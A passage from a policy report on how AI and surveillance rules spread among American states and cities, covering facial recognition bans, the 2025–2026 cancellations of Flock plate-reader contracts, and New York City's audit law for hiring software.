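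States can also compete to keep something out, as they did with hazardous waste. Arik Levinson studied the taxes that states charged on its disposal from 1989 to 1995. When states could tax waste from elsewhere at a higher rate, they had little reason to respond if a neighbour raised its general rate. After the Supreme Court barred these higher rates in 1992, states began to respond strongly to one another's taxes. A state with a low tax now risked becoming the region's dump, a harm its voters could easily see.

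Hidden harm has the opposite effect. In the version of the game with a captive firm, if legislators cannot tell a harm of 4 from a harm of 1, strict and lax rules look equally good to them, and a little lobbying decides which they choose. Companies can also choose the order in which they approach states. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a new business can start where the rules suit it and then press other places to match them. The business doesn't have to threaten to leave, because it can point to a state that has already accepted its terms.

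### What happened to welfare and pollution rules

Welfare benefits were long a leading example of a feared race to the bottom. In theory, poor people would move to generous states, so each state would cut its benefits to avoid attracting them. Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the "Race to the Bottom" in State Welfare Policy*, examined annual data for the American states from 1960 to 1990. Their model allowed poverty and benefits to affect each other, since a state's poverty may influence the benefits it sets. A state's poverty rate did not jump when its benefits outpaced its neighbours', and states made only small cuts in response to neighbours' cuts.

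In a survey of the evidence, the economist Jan K. Brueckner also found mixed results on whether poor people move for benefits, but noted that states do respond to benefit levels nearby, so legislators may be reacting to a fear of migration even if few people migrate. Brueckner adds that federal matching grants, under which Washington pays a share of each state's spending, can correct the incentive to cut. These grants were in place throughout the period Berry and colleagues studied, so their result may understate what states would do without them. Piven, in *The Race Among the States in Welfare Benefits*, objects that researchers studied the wrong group, because companies and investors can move money far more easily than poor people can move themselves, and they also influence state politicians.

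Something close to an experiment on pollution took place in the 1980s, when President Reagan handed many environmental decisions to the states. If states were inclined to race to the bottom, pollution should have risen. Millimet reports that John List and Shelby Gerking looked for evidence of this in data on companies' pollution control spending from 1973 to 1990 and on two air pollutants from 1929 to 1994. Spending rose in some industries and fell in others. Emissions did not worsen, and one of the pollutants, sulphur dioxide, may have declined. Thomas Fomby and Limin Lin searched national emissions from 1940 to 1998 for turning points, without specifying dates in advance, and found them in the late 1960s and the 1970s but not in the Reagan years.

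These results count against a dramatic race to the bottom, but they have two weaknesses. First, federal minimum standards remained in place, so states could not lower their own standards far. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, argued that competition would fail significantly if Congress repealed those minimums. State AI rules usually have no federal minimum. Second, Levinson pointed out that emissions can fall while rules are still laxer than a government concerned with everybody's welfare would have chosen, and nobody can observe what that government would have done.

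Two other studies tested whether states respond directly to each other, and they found opposite patterns. Fredriksson and Millimet compared what factories in 48 states spent on pollution control, adjusting for each state's mix of industries. States that were laxer than their neighbours tightened when the neighbours did, while stricter states did not respond, which looks like a race to the top. Woods studied mining inspectors in 23 states from 1987 to 1999, counting the violations and stop-work orders they issued per mine. Stricter states eased enforcement towards the level of their laxer competitors, while laxer states did not respond. The industries and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other. The results may differ because a state can weaken enforcement quietly while its published standards stay the same.

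Officials' beliefs may matter more than whether companies actually move. In 2005 Konisky surveyed 1,459 managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own, and almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry was fairly or very important in discouraging stricter standards. Yet respondents ranked environmental rules below labour, transport, taxes, access to customers and raw materials in deciding where companies locate. Millimet finds much stronger evidence that states react to each other's environmental policies than that those policies make firms move.

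Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reached a similar conclusion from studies of labour, the environment, company law and finance. A race requires companies to move because of regulation and governments to write rules to attract or keep them, and they found that the two rarely happen together. More often, politics within each state produces a varied set of rules. Where rules converge, the cause is usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation. A threat to leave can still change a bill if legislators believe it. Small cities near places without smoking restrictions, for example, may have believed that diners would go elsewhere.

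### When a weak rule becomes the standard

Copying can fix a weak rule in place without any race. Magnuson argues that states often want to fit in with one another, and gives four reasons why a widely used law attracts more adopters:

- Other states' experience shows its benefits and risks.
- Companies already know it, so they can predict its effects.
- Rules that fit together are worth more as more states share them.
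- Congress is less likely to intervene against a mainstream law.

Suppose that a weak AI law gives a state's residents protection worth 3 and a strong one gives protection worth 5, and that each other state already using the same text adds 0.3 to a law's value. If six states have the weak law and none has the strong one, the seventh state will choose the strong law, by 5 to 4.8. If seven states have the weak law, the eighth will choose the weak one, by 5.1 to 5, and every later state will have a greater reason to do the same. If those seven states had started with the strong law, it would have been worth 7.1 to the eighth. The early choices decide the outcome, even though every legislature would prefer the strong law if it were equally common. Alex Bores and other legislators saw this danger in a weak audit clause in New York.

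Setting a different standard from neighbouring states can raise prices. Ujjayant Chakravorty and two colleagues studied wholesale petrol prices from 1995 to 2002, when American states required many different blends to reduce air pollution. They estimated that requiring cleaner fuel across a state raised the price by 16%. They also estimated that moving from the neighbours' blend to one that no neighbour used raised it by at least 14%. A legislator could reasonably accept a slightly dirtier blend to match the neighbours and avoid the second increase.

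Magnuson's "race to the middle" also has advantages, since it discourages extreme rules and reduces conflicts between states. The theory predicts only that states will keep a rule once it is common, so a strict rule or a weak one can outlast the reasons for choosing it. The think tank R Street, which favours light regulation, worries about strict rules rather than weak ones. Its *AI Policy Contagion* (2026) argues that burdensome AI mandates are spreading, and cites states that pushed Colorado's model while Colorado's own legislators were trying to scale it back.

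### What the conditions predict for AI

The five conditions and the theory of early copying lead to different predictions for four areas of AI policy:

- **Public surveillance:** A police department cannot move to another state, so threats to relocate should matter little. The people watched are mostly residents, but they may never learn of a wrongful search, while crime is easy to see. Limits should spread where civil liberties groups are organised, and reversals should follow fear of crime. If cities mainly loosened their limits to attract companies, this prediction would be wrong.
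- **Hiring software:** Vendors can add a notice or an audit for one city's applicants and leave it out elsewhere, so a strict local law should have little effect beyond its borders. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, while employers and vendors have lobbyists. Laws should therefore lose binding duties as they spread. Companies giving every applicant in the country the strictest state's protections would count against this.
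- **Self-driving vehicles:** Companies can choose where to test and launch, so states that want the investment should offer easy permits and few conditions. Crashes are visible and harm local people, which should lead to tighter rules after serious accidents. The prediction fails if early, permissive states did not attract more testing, or if states never treated the rules as a way to attract it.
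- **Frontier models:** Developers sell nationwide, and training a separate model for one state would be very expensive. If a large state's law applies to any developer that sells there, moving its headquarters will not help a company, so the law should affect practice across the country. Lobbyists should therefore concentrate on the content of the first law, and other states should then copy it, including its gaps. Developers that kept separate safety practices for each state, or later states that wrote very different laws, would show that this prediction was wrong.

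## How did limits on police facial recognition and plate-reading cameras spread and reverse?

Limits on police surveillance show how rules spread when jurisdictions don't fear losing employers. Cities began banning facial recognition in 2019, and some lawmakers soon reversed the bans. Starting in 2025, hundreds of towns and counties ended their contracts for automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that read and store the plates of passing vehicles so police can search them. Before both of these changes, civil liberties groups were promoting a more general rule that lets elected councils decide what police may buy.

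### The ACLU's model law

In 2016 the ACLU published sample legislation called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). A council that adopts it does not need a new law for each new device, because the same procedure covers drones, phone trackers, predictive software and cameras. For a department that wants drones, the procedure would run as follows:

1. **Impact report:** Police explain how the drones work, what they cost and whom they could affect.
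2. **Use policy:** Police write rules on when officers may fly them, how long to keep the footage and who may see it.
3. **Council approval:** The council hears the public and votes. If it votes no, the police may not buy.
4. **Annual report:** Police tell the council each year how they used the drones, including complaints and breaches of the policy.
5. **Right to sue:** A resident can ask a court to stop a violation.

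The idea spread locally as well as from the ACLU's national office. The ACLU's Northern California affiliate had been circulating its own model since 2014, and Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, passed its ordinance in June 2016, a few months before the national model came out.

By December 2020 fourteen local governments and one regional body, the San Francisco Bay Area's BART rail system, had passed laws of this type. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, recorded what each one contained:

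| Provision | Laws that include it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Annual reports | 15 |
| Use policies | 15 |
| Council approval | 14 |
| Residents' right to sue | 10 |
| Ban on secrecy agreements with vendors | 4 |

Documentation requirements spread everywhere, but the clauses that give outsiders some leverage often dropped out. Palo Alto's ordinance expressly rules out private lawsuits. Elsewhere, residents usually have to notify the city and give it time to fix the problem before they can sue. Few cities banned secrecy agreements, which may hinder defendants who want to question a tool's accuracy in court. New York City requires its police to publish policies and take comments on them, but it left out the most important provision, the council's power to refuse a purchase.

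Councils that did have that power changed how police used a tool more often than whether they got it. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission debated police drones at three meetings, and at one it sent the proposed policy to a special committee because members worried about flights over large crowds. In December 2020 the city council approved the drones, but limited the purchase to models whose features the policy allowed and barred the police from spending city funds on the drones. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the second annual report was 62 pages long and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments. A council committee then asked for figures on ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire, including how many shots it had missed.

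Those are two of the best cases. DeGroff and Cahn also found places that published little or filed boilerplate, and they left open whether disclosure reduces surveillance. Their doubts deserve some weight because they wrote for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns for such laws.

### San Francisco's ban and its followers

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for a surveillance ordinance that also banned city departments from using facial recognition. It was the first American city to do so. These are 15 of the places that had acted by the middle of 2021:

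| Date | Place | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco | Part of a wider surveillance ordinance |
| June 2019 | Somerville, Massachusetts | Residents may sue, and courts exclude evidence gathered in breach |
| July 2019 | Oakland, California | Any person may sue, and anyone scanned may claim damages |
| October 2019 | Berkeley, California | Protects employees who report violations |
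| Late 2019 | Brookline and Northampton, Massachusetts | Brookline can discipline staff who break the rule |
| December 2019 | Alameda, California | A resolution, not an ordinance |
| January 2020 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Added to an existing surveillance ordinance |
| February 2020 | Springfield, Massachusetts | Excludes evidence gathered in breach |
| June 2020 | Boston | Police may not ask another agency to run a search |
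| August 2020 | Portland, Maine | Voters added penalties of up to $1,000 in November |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | Residents may sue after giving the city 30 days to comply |
| December 2020 | New Orleans | Also bans predictive policing software |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis | Excludes evidence gathered in breach |
| June 2021 | King County, Washington | Lets officials use face detection to blur people in released footage |

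The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counted 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's vote. Massachusetts legislators passed a near-total ban in December 2020, but the governor sent it back. The weaker version that became law lets police ask the registry of motor vehicles to run a search if they have a warrant or swear there is an emergency.

Of the first 13 places in the table, ten are in California or Massachusetts, where ACLU affiliates ran campaigns. EFF supplied local groups with materials through its "About Face" campaign and compared the ordinances clause by clause so that later drafters could copy the best features. Fight for the Future, an online campaign group, pressed for bans nationally. These groups probably explain the geography better than proximity to places with bans, since Nevada and Rhode Island also have neighbours with bans.

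Nine of the first 13 bans came before the summer 2020 protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, so a shared reaction to those protests, and to police use of surveillance technology against demonstrators, cannot explain most of the early bans. The wording of the ordinances also suggests copying. According to EFF, many follow Boston's definition of face surveillance, which covers software that infers anything about people from their faces as well as software that identifies them.

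Councils could hardly have learned from the results of the first bans, which were too new to have any, but they could learn about drafting. Later drafters saw that a ban on owning the software would achieve little if officers could ask someone else to use it, and some banned that too. Otherwise the record fits emulation, which the ACLU's model ordinance encourages by naming earlier adopters in its "whereas" clauses. The bans were also easy to adopt, since several of these police forces were not using facial recognition at the time.

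### Virginia and New Orleans change course

Virginia's legislature voted in 2021, with broad support from both parties, to bar local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it. In 2022 it passed such a law, sponsored by a Democratic senator and signed by a Republican governor, which lets local police use the software for listed purposes. The software must score at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and perform about equally well across demographic groups. Officers may not use it to track people in public in real time or rely on a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Supporters presented the law as a way to solve serious crimes under rules. The original ban was easy to undo because it already provided for a later law to authorise the technology.

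New Orleans loosened its facial recognition ban in July 2022, when the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches in investigations of violent crime. Killings in the city had risen sharply since 2019, the police were short of officers, and the mayor had asked for the change. The original 2020 bill would have required council approval and reporting for surveillance technology in general, but DeGroff and Cahn note that the council passed the bans without that procedure. Such a procedure lets a council tighten or loosen the conditions on a tool as circumstances change, whereas New Orleans had to either keep its ban or make an exception to it.

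The change had modest results at first. Politico reported in 2023 that police had completed 15 searches in about ten months. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Fourteen of the 15 searches concerned Black suspects. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that city police had been receiving live alerts for two years from a private network of facial recognition cameras, which the relaxed ordinance did not allow. The department had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

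San Francisco voters loosened the city's surveillance rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they need an approved policy. The city's ban on facial recognition remains. California's three-year prohibition on facial recognition in police body cameras had expired in January 2023 without a replacement.

This fits the expectation that reversals would follow fear of crime. Companies also mattered, but they influenced what the laws said and did not need to offer or withhold investment. The clearest case is Washington State, whose legislature regulated government use of facial recognition in 2020 instead of banning it. Microsoft supported the bill and employed its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, while the ACLU opposed it. The law requires public notice, at least three community meetings and an accountability report before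 an agency adopts the software, and generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance.

Like Workday's draft on hiring software, the Washington law gave legislators a respectable alternative to what campaigners wanted. But its safeguards are real, and King County, which includes Seattle, still adopted a full ban the following year. Virginia's second statute took the same general approach, though that similarity is weak evidence of copying.

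### What police did in cities with bans

EFF describes an early workaround in San Francisco, where police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of an unknown suspect. One agency ran the photograph through facial recognition without being asked, and San Francisco officers used the result.

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported more such cases, based on police records. San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring city's police. These numbers are small for big cities over several years, which suggests that the rules restrained most officers. They are minimums, however, because informal favours between detectives may leave no record.

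It is unclear how many ordinances permit this kind of help. DeGroff and Cahn marked seven of 13 laws as having an exception for information from third parties. About a year later, EFF found that 12 of 17 had no exemption for police investigating a specific crime. The two counts also seem to have used different definitions. DeGroff and Cahn list Berkeley's ordinance as having an exception, yet it forbids officials to request or use such information from any source, and requires them to destroy and log any they receive by accident. They marked San Francisco's ordinance as having no exception, yet police there used the outside match. This suggests that the wording of a ban does not reliably predict what detectives will do with a result once they have it.

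Enforcement depends mostly on lawsuits, and residents can sue only over searches they know about. Requiring police to report their searches is therefore more useful than it may seem. Excluding evidence from unlawful searches may work better still, because it gives defence lawyers a reason to ask how police found their clients.

Nobody has shown how the bans affected crime or wrongful arrests. Two studies by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared cities that had adopted facial recognition with others. The first, in 2022, associated the technology with larger racial gaps in arrests. The second, in 2024, covered 268 cities over more than two decades and associated adoption with less violent crime, with no sign of wider racial gaps in arrests for it. The second study is stronger because it follows the same cities over time, but it doesn't show what happens when a city gives up the software.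 Several of the cities with bans had never relied on it, so their bans may have had little effect. By early 2025 journalists had identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. That total is too small, and depends too much on who came forward, to show whether bans prevented any wrongful arrests.

### Hundreds of places drop their plate readers

Most of the plate readers in the second wave come from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that rents cameras to police departments, local governments and private customers. The cameras photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate. An officer can then look up where a car has been, often using other communities' cameras. The product's value comes largely from this shared network, but so does its danger, because an officer hundreds of miles away may be able to search a town's data.

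The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing over plate readers in two cities, lists local governments that have cancelled contracts for the cameras since the start of 2025. The total was 284 on 22 October 2026, but the list includes Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each. The list excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier.

| Month | Cancellations | Running total |
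|---|---|---|
| June to November 2025 | 11 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 10 | 21 |
| January 2026 | 7 | 28 |
| February | 5 | 33 |
| March | 4 | 37 |
| April | 7 | 44 |
| May | 8 | 52 |
| June | 5 | 57 |
| July | 22 | 79 |
| August | 86 | 165 |
| September | 89 | 254 |
| 1 to 22 October | 30 | 284 |

Monthly cancellations never rose above ten for a year, then quadrupled in each of the next two months. October's rate projects to about 42 cancellations for the full month, half of September's total. That could be a real slowdown, or the compilers may have been adding cases late.

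Two other counts agree reasonably well. The ACLU put the number at more than 55 in the year to mid-July, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, recorded 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot (2026). The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reported that the group's August total had passed 90 by early September. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions and gives approximate dates, so the similar August totals are partly luck. All three organisations oppose the cameras, but cancellations are public acts that anybody can check.

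### Why they cancelled

Most of the early cancellations followed discoveries about who could see the data. Mountain View, California, had designed its pilot programme to exclude out-of-state agencies and immigration enforcement, but an audit found that the system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had gained access. The city shut off all 30 cameras, and in February 2026 its council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Evanston and Oak Park, in Illinois, cancelled after a state investigation into data sharing.

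Reports of misuse by officers followed. The Record, citing the Texas governor's office, reported that a grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, had indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges. Los Angeles police decided in July not to renew their contract with Flock, after an audit alleged that in two months officers had investigated 161 people whose cars the system had wrongly flagged as stolen. The department said it objected to the contract giving Flock ownership of the data.

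The Institute for Justice gives a reason for nearly every entry, most often complaints from residents. Itasca County, Minnesota, instead called the cameras "easy money to cut". St. Louis County, in the same state, dropped its contract after thieves took half of its cameras.

As with the facial recognition bans, the question is whether these places influenced one another or reacted separately to the same news. Both clearly happened. Much of the summer surge looks like a common reaction, because national coverage of police misuse reached every town at once and many councils cited it. But some entries record direct influence. Springfield, Oregon, cancelled in December 2025 after revelations in neighbouring Eugene, which cancelled the same month, as did the surrounding county. In September 2026, several police agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, announced their exits in a joint statement.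 Menasha, also in Wisconsin, is a case of learning in the strict sense, because its police chief told the council that Flock's dealings with other municipalities had greatly reduced his trust in the company.

State governments in Texas and Florida added to the pressure on cities and counties. On 28 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped Texas state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before The Texas Tribune revealed that an agency had used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them. On 31 August Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways. Neither order required a city to cancel its contract, but the city of Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state funding when it did so, and several Florida counties cancelled after the state revoked roadside permits. Many Florida sheriffs went further than the order and switched off all their cameras.

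The two orders came too late to explain most of August's 86 cancellations, and local officials seldom cited them even afterwards. Their larger effect may have been political, since a Republican sheriff who dropped the cameras in September was following a Republican governor.

### Each exit makes the next one easier

Henrico County, Virginia, announced in early October 2026 that it was ending its contract for Flock cameras, and the neighbouring city of Richmond followed four days later (Moomaw, 2026, *After Henrico drops Flock cameras, Avula says Richmond won’t renew contract either*). Richmond's mayor, Danny Avula, cited growing concern among residents and said the decisions of "our regional partners" affected how useful the technology could be (Harris, 2026, *Richmond is Dropping Flock, But the Technology Could Remain*).

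Avula's second reason is a mechanism that the facial recognition bans lacked, and a small example shows how far it could go. Suppose five neighbouring cities share their cameras. Each city's own cameras are worth 4 to it, and access to each partner's cameras adds 1, so with all five taking part the system is worth 8 to each. The cost, counting both the fee and residents' objections, differs from city to city:

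| City | Cost | Partners left when it decides | Value to the city | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5, after a scandal | 4 | 8 | Leaves |
| B | 7.5 | 3 | 7 | Leaves |
| C | 6.5 | 2 | 6 | Leaves |
| D | 5.5 | 1 | 5 | Leaves |
| E | 3 | 0 | 4 | Stays |

Only A had a scandal. B, C and D were content to take part while everyone else did, but each left because the one before it had. Magnuson's argument about fitting in with other states also applies in reverse, because a shared system that gains value as members join loses value as they leave.

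Real networks are less fragile than this because an agency can search cameras across the country and loses only some of them when a neighbour leaves. Avula also named residents' concerns first. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice expects the loss of cameras to weaken the network, but he is campaigning for that outcome.

Sharing plate data also has drawbacks for small towns. The council of Bridgewater, Virginia, cancelled its plate-reading cameras after news outlets reported that police across the country had searched the town's data millions of times. The town paid for the cameras and had to answer to its residents, but most of the benefit of those searches went elsewhere.

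### Flock's reply, and cities that wanted a different supplier

A Flock spokesperson told reporters in August that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities used its products. If the 5,000 figure is right, the 284 cancellations amount to less than 6% of its customers. The ten-to-one ratio is harder to assess because, according to TechSpot, Flock did not disclose how many customers it had gained. Its count of nonrenewals may also exclude contracts that ended early, which make up most of the Institute for Justice list.

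Flock made that statement before September, the worst month so far. On 2 December it announced that it was cutting 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The company was still growing, so its earlier claim may have been true at the time. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) links the company's troubles to police misuse and the contracts it lost as a result.

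The backlash also led Flock to cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven and to change its terms to forbid using the system to stalk or harass people. The new default also applies in towns that kept their cameras without complaint, so their residents gained some protection because other towns left. But no law stops Flock from restoring the 30-day default.

Some governments objected to the supplier more than to the technology. The council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew for 2027 and gave police 120 days to find a provider that offered more control over data. Its mayor told Lee that the city did not oppose the technology. Dunwoody, Georgia, twice delayed a decision, negotiated extra safeguards and then renewed with Flock. Other cities refused replacement cameras as well. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's and Albany, California, rejected Motorola's.

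When a city cancels its plate-reading cameras, even without replacing them, its residents can still be tracked. The city of Newburgh, New York, left Flock, but drivers cross every day into the neighbouring town of the same name, which kept its cameras. In Asheville, North Carolina, other governments' cameras remain inside the city.

### How the two waves differ

The bans on facial recognition came mainly from Democratic-leaning cities. The cancellations cross party lines, unlike the recent state policies that DellaVigna and Kim studied, which spread mostly between political allies. The 30 entries for October in the Institute for Justice's list come from 15 states, including Georgia and Texas as well as Massachusetts and Connecticut. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that a drive to a petrol station was "none of the government's damn business", and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican,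 opened an inquiry into Flock.

One reason is that people with opposite politics can fear the same database. In TechSpot, Catherine Crump, a Berkeley law professor, cited reports that a Texas sheriff's office had searched the network for a woman who had an abortion, and that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. Avula, an immigrant, worried about immigration enforcement.

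The visibility of plate-reading cameras also mattered. Few people ever learn that police have run their face through a database, but a camera on a pole is easy to see, and Flock's logs let auditors count improper searches. Voters could then point to specific harms, which is one of the conditions under which limits should tighten.

The second wave was also much faster. It took three years for 17 communities to ban facial recognition, while 175 governments dropped their plate readers in August and September 2026 alone. Ending a contract may need only a letter, whereas a ban needs a definition, exceptions, an enforcement clause and a vote. The Institute for Justice records that a police chief or sheriff's office made the announcement in eight of October's 30 cases, and a mayor in two more. The insurance commissioners who adopted a model bulletin on AI could also act without a legislature, and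 they moved quickly too. There were also far more places with a contract to cancel than with a campaign for a ban.

The cities in the second wave gave up more in practice. Richmond has 99 fixed cameras under a contract worth about $285,000. Its police chief, Rick Edwards, says detectives use them in cases ranging from missing children to homicides, and he told Harris that the department would notice the loss. In Richmond and elsewhere, the evidence for such benefits is mostly individual cases that police choose to present, and some agencies saw little benefit from their own cameras. Salida, Colorado, ended its contract for lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited the low number of stolen vehicles recovered.

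An ordinance against facial recognition binds future police chiefs and councils until a council publicly repeals it. Cancelling a plate-reader contract changes what police do immediately but creates no rule, so a department could sign a new contract after the next frightening crime. New Orleans needed a recorded vote to loosen its facial recognition ban, but a town that let its camera contract lapse might not need a vote to sign a new one.

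Some governments have restricted future use of plate readers. Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned them when they cancelled their contracts. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval, and the Los Angeles Police Commission now requires public input and a vote on any new contract. These approval rules repeat the central step of the ACLU's 2016 model ten years later, but only for plate readers.

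San Diego has had such a procedure for all police surveillance since 2022. In November 2026, its council voted to turn off Flock's plate readers and 500 smart streetlights. The vote was unanimous (KOGO News, *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras*, 2026), after several members had changed their position (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026).

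Richmond's contract with Flock runs until 30 June 2027. Avula has suggested replacing Flock with a closed network for Virginia alone, where governments in the state would set the rules and hold the data. In 2025 an analyst from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives violated department policy by using Richmond's system for immigration cases, and in 2026 a police sergeant improperly passed data to an FBI agent. A Virginia-only network would make the first kind of breach harder, but an officer with a login could still pass data to outsiders.

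## What happened to algorithmic accountability rules as they were copied?

Richmond could leave Flock by letting a contract run out, but a government that objects to how private companies use software to choose employees, borrowers or tenants has to impose duties on those companies and find somebody to check that they comply. American cities and states tried three approaches: an audit law for hiring software in New York City, a broad duty to prevent discrimination in Colorado, and bans, beginning in San Francisco, on one kind of rent-setting software.

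### New York City's task force and its hiring law

New York City's first attempt came in 2017, when council member James Vacca proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of the programs they used to make decisions about residents. The council dropped this requirement before any other government could copy it. Instead, it passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force to study the subject. The task force reported in November 2019 without ever getting a full list of the systems in use.

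A later law requires agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. The state comptroller still concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). In another audit, the comptroller noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026).

In late 2021 the council turned to private employers and passed Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023 after two delays. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

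Under the city's rules, these duties apply only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Workday's "controlling factor" clause gives employers a similar choice.

### What an audit must compute

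For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members the tool accepts. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a program screens 400 men and 300 women for a sales job and passes 200 men and 90 women on to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Federal agencies have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to pass 120 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to raise it.

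For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a serious disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate.

Missing data can also distort the ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, for a ratio of 0.9, and 20 of another 100 applicants who left the question about sex blank also pass. If all 100 of those applicants were women, the women's true pass rate would be 65 out of 200, and the ratio would fall to 0.65. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied 116 published audits and found that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule once applicants of unknown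 sex or race were taken into account.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits the way a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers that recruit graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

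The study cannot show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may notify applicants by email, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law.

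The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit, because the highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

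By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which favours stricter rules, but the team published its data so others can check it.

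In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's summary, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but the city hotline misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The department found one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same 32. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools.

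The comptroller's review shows that weak enforcement caused part of the failure, and the city can fix that without changing the law. But better inspectors would still be bound by the narrow definition and could not order an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio.

### What other governments took from the law

Many state bills on hiring software followed the template of New York City's Local Law 144, although in 2024 there was still little evidence of how well the law worked. Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), the amended act, in force since January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI and forbids them to use it in a discriminatory way. Unlike New York City's law, it bans discriminatory use but does not require an audit. Illinois may not have borrowed from New York City at all, since a human rights law is an obvious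 place for a ban on discrimination.

A rejected applicant in Chicago therefore has a stronger legal claim than one in Brooklyn but is less likely to see the statistics that would support it. A state could combine the Illinois prohibition with a New York audit without inventing a new rule.

Local Law 144 also seems to have changed little outside New York City. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools widely but has chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. This is only one employer, but its choice fits the expectation that companies will respond to a local rule on hiring software only in the place that imposed it.

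### Colorado's broad duty

Colorado's law covered far more than hiring. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it four weeks later, on 8 May. It could move that quickly because the bill closely followed one that James Maroney was sponsoring in Connecticut. Rodriguez and Maroney both belonged to the legislators' working group on AI.

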